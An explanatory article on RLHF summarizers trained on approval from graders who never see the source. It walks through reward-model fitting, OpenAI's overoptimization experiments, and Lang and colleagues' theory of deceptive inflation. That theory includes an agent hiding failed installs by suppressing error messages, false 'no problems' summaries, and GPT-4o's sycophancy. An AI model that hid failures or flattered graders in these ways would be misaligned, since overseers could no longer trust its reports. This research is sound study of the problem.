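# Training summarizers on approval from reviewers who see only the summary

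## How can a summarizer be trained by people who never check the source?

A summarizer is a language model that condenses a longer text, the source, into a shorter one. Developers often train summarizers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgments of a model's output into a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward. The method doesn't require these people to read the source. If they judge the summary alone, a false summary that reads well can receive as high a reward as a true one, and sometimes a higher one. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that is too long or too specialized for a person to check directly.

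Suppose a software company runs automated tests every night, producing a log of several thousand lines. Some logs record a serious fault, such as a backup that will not restore. A language model summarizes each log in one paragraph, and a reviewer approves or rejects the summary without opening the log. The company then trains the model on the reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer need not be careless for this to happen. People use summaries to avoid reading the source, so they are usually in a poor position to grade them.

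### From preferences to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. The same procedure would work for the test log with little change. It starts with a model that already writes passable summaries because it has learned to imitate human-written ones.

The company first samples two summaries of the same log and asks the reviewer which one deserves approval. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 64,832 such comparisons. Some compared the outputs of successive models, and others compared a model's summary with the one the post's author had written.

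The second step is to fit a reward model, which predicts these choices so that training can continue without a person judging every summary. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the summarizer, with an extra output layer that produces a single number. For each comparison, the fitting procedure tries to make this quantity small:

    loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) )

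Here x is the source, y_preferred is the summary the grader chose, y_other is the one the grader rejected, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of source x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the score gap is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the grader would choose y_preferred. The logarithm is natural. If the two scores are equal, the estimate is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. Only gaps between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

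In the third step the summarizer itself changes. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring text more likely in future. The full reward has a second term:

    R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy, given source x, writes summary y, and π_start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The coefficient β sets how heavily the second term counts. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and so the term goes by the name of KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. Suppose the starting model would have written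 a certain summary one time in ten and the policy now writes it every time. The log ratio is then log 10, about 2.3, and the charge is about 0.12 points of reward.

The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those used to train the reward model, whose scores are most reliable on such summaries. It measures only distance from the starting model, so a true summary and a false one receive the same penalty if they were equally likely under the starting model and are equally likely under the current policy.

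### Approval and faithfulness

The only information about a summary's quality that enters the training loss is the grader's approval, which is the score or preference the grader gives, whether or not the summary deserves it. The company wants faithfulness, which is the degree to which a summary says only what the source supports and omits nothing that would change the reader's decision.

A summary can meet either half of that definition and fail the other. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate summaries for faithfulness, includes a strict criterion for single sentences: every factual claim must have direct support in the source or follow trivially from it. A summary of the test log could meet that criterion in every sentence, reporting truthfully that the login tests passed and that the run took its usual time, and still fail the reviewer by leaving out the backup. Stiennon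 and colleagues used separate scales for accuracy and coverage, plus one for overall quality as a representation of the post and one for coherence, meaning how easily the summary reads on its own. A person without the source can judge only coherence directly and has to guess at the other three.

Goodhart's law, as popularly worded, describes the danger of training on a stand-in: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a model rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no better. Similarly,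 approval may track faithfulness fairly well among the summaries a model writes before it is trained on approval, but stop tracking it afterwards.

RLHF uses two proxies. The reward model's score is a proxy for the reviewer's approval, and OpenAI, describing its Reddit work, called the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences". The difference between score and approval is reward-model error. Approval is in turn a proxy for the summary's actual quality, and the difference between those two is grader error. The company can reduce reward-model error by collecting more verdicts, but more verdicts don't reduce grader error if the reviewer never opens the log.

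### What the grader has seen

The two formulas have no term for what the grader looked at, so the same training code runs whether the grader studied the source or never had it. In practice, graders work under at least four arrangements.

Stiennon and colleagues let their labelers read the Reddit posts, but first had them write a "naive interpretation" of each summary, meaning what they took it to say on its own. The labelers then read the post and compared the summaries. The exercise exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would have missed. It also suited the researchers' definition of quality, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, though the labelers themselves had the post. Checking was quick because the posts were short, and the researchers remarked that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice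 by reading the original.

Some graders still check summaries against the source, at least for evaluation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gave each human evaluator a source document and six anonymous summaries in random order, with instructions to verify the summaries' claims against the document first. Evaluating summaries this way is a smaller job than supplying tens of thousands of training labels.

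A grader may also have the source but no time to read it. The reviewer in the example could be in this position, with the log one click away and forty other approvals waiting. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that people need more time to evaluate everything a language model has read and done as its tasks grow more complex, and they expect evaluators by default to see only part of it. Documented cases from live training are harder to find, but the closest may be at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Users can open the code the agent has edited, but the reward is based on their responses no matter how closely they looked.

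Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think feedback will improve because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That is plausible when users can see the outcome directly, as when a program crashes, but less plausible when they read only the agent's closing message.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, cut each book into about 200 passages and had a model summarize each one. The model then summarized those summaries in batches of ten to thirteen, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers compared outputs at each level. Above the lowest level, they judged a summary only against the summaries it was made from, without consulting the book. The researchers estimated that having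 someone read a whole book for each label would have cost over 50 times as much. They would have liked labelers to go back to the original text when the lower summaries were confusing or contradictory, but their models could take in only a limited length of text, and the change would have complicated both the software and the labelers' task.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a character in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which saw that passage without the rest of the chapter, summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeler one level up, who saw only that summary, would have no reason to mark down a higher-level summary that repeated the proposal. For the final test, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 books. Ratings of the full-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings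 for any of the separate steps, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating from level to level.

Many users of chat assistants are in the same position as a reviewer who reads only the summary. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the web pages the model consulted. Companies train on such ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes and said user feedback had likely amplified it. The ratings covered all kinds of chat, so the episode is evidence that approval from people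 who have not seen the source can be used in training, but only weak evidence about summaries.

A closer parallel to the test log is a coding agent that runs commands for some time and then describes what it did to a user who was elsewhere. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* tells business customers that the company may train on their chats and coding sessions if they send feedback through the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The policy permits this training but does not show that any particular rating became a reward, and Anthropic does not train on responses to the session survey in Claude Code, its coding agent. Some developers limit their use of such ratings for technical reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were too easy to exploit as a direct reward, so they were used only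 as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

### What the reward model has seen

A reward model can receive the source even when the grader does not. In the Reddit work, it received both the post and the summary, which is why its score is written r(x, y) rather than r(y). The software company could likewise give its reward model the entire log, even though the reviewer never opens it.

Giving the reward model the test log would help much less than it seems to. The pairwise loss reaches its minimum when the gap between two scores equals the log-odds that the reviewer prefers the first summary to the second. A reviewer who sees only the two summaries can judge them by their wording and by general beliefs about how often test runs go wrong, but not by what the log contains. The log-odds for a given pair of summaries are therefore the same whichever log they came from, and the best-fitting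 reward model ranks them without regard to the log. With limited data, the model might pick up some accidental dependence on the log, but the labels would not make that dependence favor accurate summaries.

The opposite mismatch also loses information. If the reviewer sees the log but the reward model does not, the reward model gives a sentence such as "all backups restored normally" the same score whether or not it is true that night. The reward model can learn only how often that sentence deserves approval over many nights.

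*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes an experiment in which small language models acted as customer-service agents for simulated customers. The customers saw the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the task had been done. A separate judge model then decided which attempts the agent should learn from that night. The judge saw only the customer's request and reaction, not the agent's work, so when a customer politely thanked the agent for a task it had failed, the failure could enter training as a success.

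## What did OpenAI's summarization work find about pushing a reward too far?

OpenAI researchers trained summarizers on human preferences in two projects, published in 2019 and 2020. In both, the labelers had the source text. The first project produced a summarizer that won approval by copying from that text. In the second, the researchers deliberately trained some summarizers too far on a reward model's scores, until labelers disliked the summaries that the model scored highest. This failure, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, is usually called overoptimization.

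### Copying in the 2019 project

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers working through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions were to read the text first, favor summaries that accurately stated its important points, and count information not in the text as a fault. The researchers collected new labels throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times as the summarizer changed.

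After 60,000 labels, the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It copied selectively, starting its news summaries with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:".

Labelers preferred these copies to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, a result that Ziegler and colleagues called worrisome. An even cruder program, which copied the first three sentences of the source, beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

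The copies were at least mostly accurate. The researchers read 30 summaries from each dataset and judged that the source supported every statement in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries produced 8 and 19 accurate ones. A model trained on preferences after imitation copied much less (6% of the time on Reddit posts, 30% on news) and produced 11 and 20. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of sentences that did not belong together.

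The copying arose partly because the starting model sometimes copied accurately and nobody had asked the labelers to penalize copying, so training reinforced it. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some labelers took a shortcut by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the text, which is quick and very easy. The constant flow of new labels made quality control harder, and the researchers did not catch the problem in time. When two researchers labeled the same Reddit examples, they picked the same summary 61% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A researcher and a hired labeler agreed less often, 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix and 46% according to its main text.

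The shortcut happened to favor accuracy, because a sentence copied whole from a text usually stays true. But what the labelers checked still differed from what the researchers wanted, and the win rates could not show this because the same pool of labelers provided both the training labels and the final judgments. Ziegler and colleagues called this way of evaluating a model "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

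### The overoptimization experiment of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first project, put much of their effort into getting better labels. They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On a subset of comparisons where labelers could see the post, they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (77% versus 73%, where chance would give 50%).

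With these labels, the larger model produced summaries that labelers preferred to the reference summaries about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. The researchers then asked how far they could train a summarizer to raise its scores from a fixed reward model before those scores became useless. They used an earlier reward model called rm3, which had 1.3 billion parameters and had learned from about three-quarters as many comparisons as the final version.

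OpenAI trained a range of summarizers against rm3, changing only how strongly the KL penalty held each one to the starting model. Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences from the starting model of 3.8, 9.4 and 19, and the most extreme summarizer reached about 250. KL divergence is an average of a logarithm, so the change is larger than these numbers suggest. At a divergence of 19, a typical summary is e^19 times, or about 180 million times, as likely under the trained model as under the starting model. At 250, the factor has 109 digits.

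Labelers compared summaries from each of these models with the reference summaries, and the researchers compared the labelers' preference rates with the rates rm3 predicted. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference rate fell below the prediction and then declined while the prediction kept rising.

The eight published samples from the most extreme model all sound alike. One Reddit user's own summary said that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's version begins, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Most of the others also describe somebody "stubbornly" doing something despite a reasonable compromise, then add a string of question marks, some profanity and a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of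 the posts.

Some of the summaries also get facts wrong. One user described a girlfriend who covered her tracks on social networks. In the model's summary, she is "obsessively snooping through personal stuff", which is close to the opposite of what the user described.

The pleas for help may come from a flaw that the researchers found in a later reward model of the same size. They took reference summaries from a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" at the end. This model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two times in three. A larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did so about one time in four. A summarizer trained on a reward with such a flaw can learn to exploit it on every post, including posts where no labeler would have wanted the question.

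None of this describes the summarizers OpenAI presented as its main result, which ended at divergences of 14 and 18. The extreme model was a stress test, and a reader could immediately see that it had failed.

### ROUGE and summary length

Pushing a reward too far can lower quality even when the reward isn't learned. Before 2020, researchers often trained summarizers on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three of their reward models using best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The starting model writes N summaries, up to 2,048 in this comparison, and the one with the highest score is kept. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

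ROUGE also became less informative as the summarizers improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. On this harder set, the reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, so the reward model had little room to do better.

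The reward model's clearest bias was toward longer summaries. The researchers had labelers make small edits that improved existing summaries, then tested whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions to the originals. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit made a summary longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time.

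The trained summarizers wrote summaries close to the limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Length accounted for about a third of the larger feedback model's advantage over the model trained by imitation. Within that limit, labelers also preferred longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, so only part of the lengthening was due to reward model error.

### A formula for the curve

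Tracing the whole curve with human labels would cost too much, so for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

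The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

    best-of-n:               R(d) = d (a − b d)
    reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d (a − b log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b come from fitting the data. Roughly, a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain.

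For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and the gain is gone by d = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks with a gain of 1 at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 (the best of about 150 answers). At d = 4, which is a divergence of 16 (the best of about 24 million), the chosen answer is on average no better than a random one. Halving b doubles both the gain at the peak and the d at which it occurs. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and the gain is gone at e times that distance. The researchers do not expect this formula to hold very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

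The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held in experiments up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized made little difference to where the peak fell.

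A stronger KL penalty made the model end up closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their particular settings.

They also considered why quality should fall at all instead of levelling off. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score X plus independent random noise Z, both normally distributed. Among answers with a given score, the expected true score is

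    E[X | score] = E[X] + (score − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true scores do, each extra point of reward brings half a point of real quality, so noise alone would not make quality decline. The researchers thought declines happened mainly because optimization produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer apply. The slang-filled summaries of 2020 fit this explanation well, since nothing in that year's training data could have looked much like them.

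### What newer work has changed

Later research has shown that the curve is common but not inevitable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell with these methods too, so removing the reward model does not prevent the problem.

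*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which further optimization never lowers quality. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the top-ranked answer does no harm. Whether optimization does harm depends on whether the errors favor the kind of output it produces. The paper also draws on a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished outputs. With these methods, quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

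The 2022 formulas left the effect of the number of labels unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for it:

    gain ≲ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(pM) } )

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of n random draws from a bell curve beats the average by about σ√(2 log n). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can't support a better choice than the best relevant answer among them. Once K exceeds log(pM), the labels provide no more information to guide optimization, and continuing risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

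The limit rises very slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by about 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the peak scores closely, though plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings. They have not tested the prediction with human preferences. They also have not tested it on a model being trained, because their experiments only selected or reweighted finished answers.

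### Ensembles and fresh labels

Using several reward models is an obvious defense against a summarizer that exploits the errors of one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, proportional to the variance of the scores.

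Suppose the five models give a summary scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The 7 is probably an error that a summarizer could exploit. Averaging the scores gives 3, so the error still raises the reward. Taking the lowest score gives 2. The third method subtracts half the variance, which is 4, from the average and gives 1, so the summarizer has a reason to avoid whatever raised the fifth model's score.

As in the earlier OpenAI experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. Coste and colleagues also ran a version in which they flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate the disagreement among real labelers. With best-of-n sampling, they found no overoptimization when they used the lowest score or penalized disagreement among the reward models, even at n = 12,500. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Overoptimization was harder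 to control with reinforcement learning, where the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues were more guarded, writing in the title of a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. If all five models score a bad summary 7, the average and the lowest score are both 7 and the variance is zero. Five models trained on the same mistaken labels are likely to agree in this way. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their experiment did not test what happens when graders all err in the same direction.

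Another remedy is to pause training periodically, collect new labels on what the summarizer now writes, and refit the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* implies that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

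The kind of label seems to matter as well. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a stronger model as the expert judge, which gave both numerical scores and written comments. In every round, a reward model trained on the scores alone went wrong within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, but further training exploited it again just as fast. A reward model trained on the full written feedback was much more robust.

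### What the labelers could see

The falling half of the curve is visible only if the judge can recognize worse work. In 2020 the judges were labelers who could read the post, and in most of the later experiments a gold model's scores defined true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names the case these experiments leave out as its main limitation: labels can themselves differ from what people want, for instance when labelers choose an option that only appears to match their intent. Larger reward models, ensembles and extra labels do not reduce this error.

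A reviewer who sees only the summary would still have rejected the worst of the 2020 output, because misspellings and profanity can be spotted without the source, but could not have known that the girlfriend in the post was hiding things, not snooping. If a summarizer's errors were written in clear, ordinary sentences, approval could keep rising as KL divergence increased, with the reward model predicting that approval correctly at every point.

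An accident in the 2019 project suggests how fluent such failures can be. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories cheerfully, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, but the error also changed the KL penalty so that the model stayed close to natural language. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The labelers could see that the text was bad and kept rating it low, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. If the model had instead written false summaries, labelers without the source text could not have seen that anything was wrong.

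The copying shortcut also depended on the source, because labelers in 2019 could reward copied sentences only by matching them against the post or article. That comparison tied their hasty judgments to the truth. A reviewer who never opens the test log can't make a similar comparison.

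## Why would a grader without the source reward the wrong summary?

The labelers who judged OpenAI's over-trained summarizers could read the post, and their approval fell as the summaries got worse. A summary-only grader (a person or model that scores a summary without consulting its source) may keep approving summaries as they get worse, even when the grader is careful and the reward model predicts the grader's verdicts perfectly.

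### Reward-model error and grader error

Let a(x, y) be the average approval that graders give summary y of source x, and let v(x, y) be the summary's true worth on the same scale. The gap between the reward and the worth is then the sum of the two errors described earlier, reward-model error and grader error:

    r(x, y) − v(x, y) = [ r(x, y) − a(x, y) ] + [ a(x, y) − v(x, y) ]

Suppose reviewers approve of a false summary 80% of the time, and the reward model estimates that rate from n independent verdicts. The estimate has a standard error of 0.4/√n, which is 0.04 after 100 verdicts and 0.004 after 10,000. If the summary's true worth is −2, the grader error is 0.8 − (−2) = 2.8 regardless of the number of verdicts.

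Grader error causes harm when graders overrate false summaries more than true ones. Like reward-model error, it is harmless if it is the same for every summary.

Giving the reward model the log does not solve this, because the verdicts of reviewers who never open the log contain no information about what is in it. Their verdicts can reflect a fault only if they learn about it some other way, such as when somebody tries to restore the backup before they give their verdicts.

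### The test log in numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 30% of the nightly backup logs contain a fault. Reviewers give a summary that reports "no problems" an approval score of 0.8, whether or not it is true, and give an honest report of a fault 0.6. To the company, a faithful summary is worth 1 and a false "no problems" is worth −2, because someone may rely on a backup that does not work.

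Training on approval favors a summarizer that writes "no problems" every night over one that always tells the truth. The truthful summarizer gets an average approval of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, while the other gets 0.80. Yet the truthful summaries are worth 1, and the "no problems" summaries are worth only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1 on average.

How far training moves toward constant reassurance depends on the KL penalty. At the best trade-off, all the summaries that the model might write for a given log have the same full reward, r − β log(π/π_start). If one had a higher full reward than another, the model could gain by writing it more often. Solving for π gives

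    π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the reward equals the approval, a false reassurance on a night with a fault gets a reward 0.2 higher than a candid report, so training multiplies the odds of a false reassurance by exp(0.2/β). If the starting model reassures falsely on 10% of those nights (odds of 1 to 9), a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and raises the rate to 45%.

| Model | False reassurance on fault nights | Average approval | Average worth |
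|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 0.746 | 0.91 |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 23% | 0.754 | 0.79 |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 45% | 0.767 | 0.59 |
| Trained, β = 0.05 | 86% | 0.792 | 0.23 |

Approval rises in every row, so a plot of approval against KL divergence would not show the decline seen with OpenAI's labelers in 2020. False reassurance also takes little divergence from the starting model. At a β of 0.05, the KL divergence averaged over all nights is about 0.5, and a model that reassured every night would reach only 0.7. OpenAI's main summarizers ended at 14 and 18. The comparison is rough, because real summaries differ in wording as well as in verdict, but it suggests that a KL penalty loose enough to allow ordinary improvements in style would do little to prevent false reassurance.

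The example assumes that reviewers approve of reassurance more often than of fault reports. They could do so even with no preference for good news. Suppose an early summarizer misreads 10% of the logs from clean nights and 10% of the logs from nights with faults. The reviewer knows this and approves of each summary in proportion to the chance that it is right. Out of 100 nights, the summarizer correctly reports "no problems" on 63 and wrongly on 3, so 95% of its reassurances are right. It correctly reports a fault on 27 nights and raises a false alarm on 7, so only 79% of its fault reports are right. Faults are rarer than clean nights, so false alarms make up a larger share of the fault reports than missed faults do of the reassurances. A well-calibrated reviewer who cares only about accuracy would therefore still give reassurances an approval rate 0.16 higher than fault reports.

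A much smaller bias could also do damage if training optimized hard enough for the reviewers' approval. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes what happens when people's choices confuse what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. In the paper's main example, even slight confusion produces a learned reward whose best policy is severely misaligned. Reviewers could make a related mistake with test logs. They want to read "no problems" because it usually means that the backups work, but a reward fitted to their verdicts would favor the phrase even when the backups don't work.

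### Lang and colleagues' theory

Lang and colleagues analyzed RLHF for any task in which the grader sees only part of what happened. In their model, an AI system produces a sequence of states, s. For the test log, this would include both the log and the finished summary. The grader receives an observation, o, which here would be the summary alone, and forms a belief, B(s|o), about what lies behind it. This belief assigns a probability to each possible sequence. The true return, G(s), is the total reward that the sequence deserves. Since the grader can't see s, the grader judges an observation by the return it would have on average under the belief:

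    apparent return of o = Σ_s B(s|o) G(s)

When the grader compares two observations, it prefers the first with probability σ(k × the difference in apparent return). The function σ is the same one used in the reward model's loss, and k sets how consistently the grader picks the observation that looks better.

An ordinary RLHF system treats the grader's choices as if the grader had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns, up to an additive constant, the apparent return of each sequence, which Lang and colleagues call the observation return, G_obs(s). Training then produces the policy that looks best to the grader, which may not be the best one.

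Lang and colleagues set aside AI systems that report on their own results, such as an asset manager that falsely tells its client the investments are growing. In their model, what the grader sees depends only on the state of the environment. A summarizer still fits the model if the finished summary counts as part of that state.

The theory separates two kinds of error. If a sequence looks better than it is, the excess of G_obs over G is its overestimation error, E⁺. If it looks worse than it is, the shortfall is its underestimation error, E⁻. A policy can therefore improve its appearance by making the grader overestimate more or underestimate less, and each route has a harmful version:

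- Deceptive inflation: compared with the truly best policy, the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average observation return.
- Overjustification: compared with the truly best policy, the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true return.

Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrated both with childhood chores in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Daniel Filan. A child who has to clean the house but wants to go and play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see work going on. This is overjustification, because the parents learn something true but the cleaning takes longer and they can't watch television in peace. A summarizer would overjustify in a similar way if it listed every passed test to prove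 that it had read the log, which would make the one result that mattered hard to find.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately left the system's internal reasoning out of the definitions. Trial and error during training only has to favor behavior that leaves the grader with worse beliefs.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, states that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes a few lines. For every sequence,

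    E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

Switching from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the average observation return and lowers the average true return. The right-hand side therefore rises on average, so the left-hand side must too. This requires E⁺ to rise, E⁻ to fall, or both, and these changes meet the two definitions.

The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the grader chooses according to the formula above, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest observation return. Lang and colleagues consider the choice formula optimistic because real people choose less systematically, and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The assumption about training is less safe, because a real run stops early, usually under a KL penalty, and the theorem gives no lower limit on the harm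 from such a run.

### The hidden error message

Lang and colleagues analyzed a case similar to the test log. An AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The grader sees only a log of messages. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation does not appear in the log.

Installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, or 5 + r if the agent hides the failure, where r is how much more the grader dislikes a hidden failure than an open one. If the driver appears in the log but CUDA doesn't, the grader assigns probability p_hide to the agent having failed and hidden it, and the remaining probability to the agent never having tried.

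An open failure has a total return of 1 − 5 = −4, and the grader sees it for what it is. A hidden failure has an apparent return of 1 − p_hide(5 + r). Hiding looks better whenever

    p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so a grader who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will still reward the agent for hiding it. An open failure loses the full 5 points, while the suspected one loses an expected 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. The grader would have to dislike concealment much more for ordinary suspicion to stop it from rewarding the silent log. At r = 20, the threshold falls to 20%.

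With r = 1, p_hide = 0.5 and an even chance that the installation succeeds, installing CUDA openly has an average return of 3.5, both true and apparent. Suppressing errors lowers the true return to 3 but raises the apparent return to 4.5, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation because the grader overestimates the result by 1.5 points on average.

Suspicion causes a different problem when the CUDA installation will probably fail. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should install only the driver, for a return of 1. But a grader with p_hide = 0.9 suspects that the resulting silence hides a failed attempt, and so gives it an apparent return of −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA looks better, with an average return of −2.5. RLHF therefore selects an agent that makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding one. This is called overjustification.

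Lang and colleagues trained small policies on the choices of a simulated grader, and the policies switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the formula predicts. The simulated grader had the beliefs that the theory assumes, so the experiment confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about how suspicious people are.

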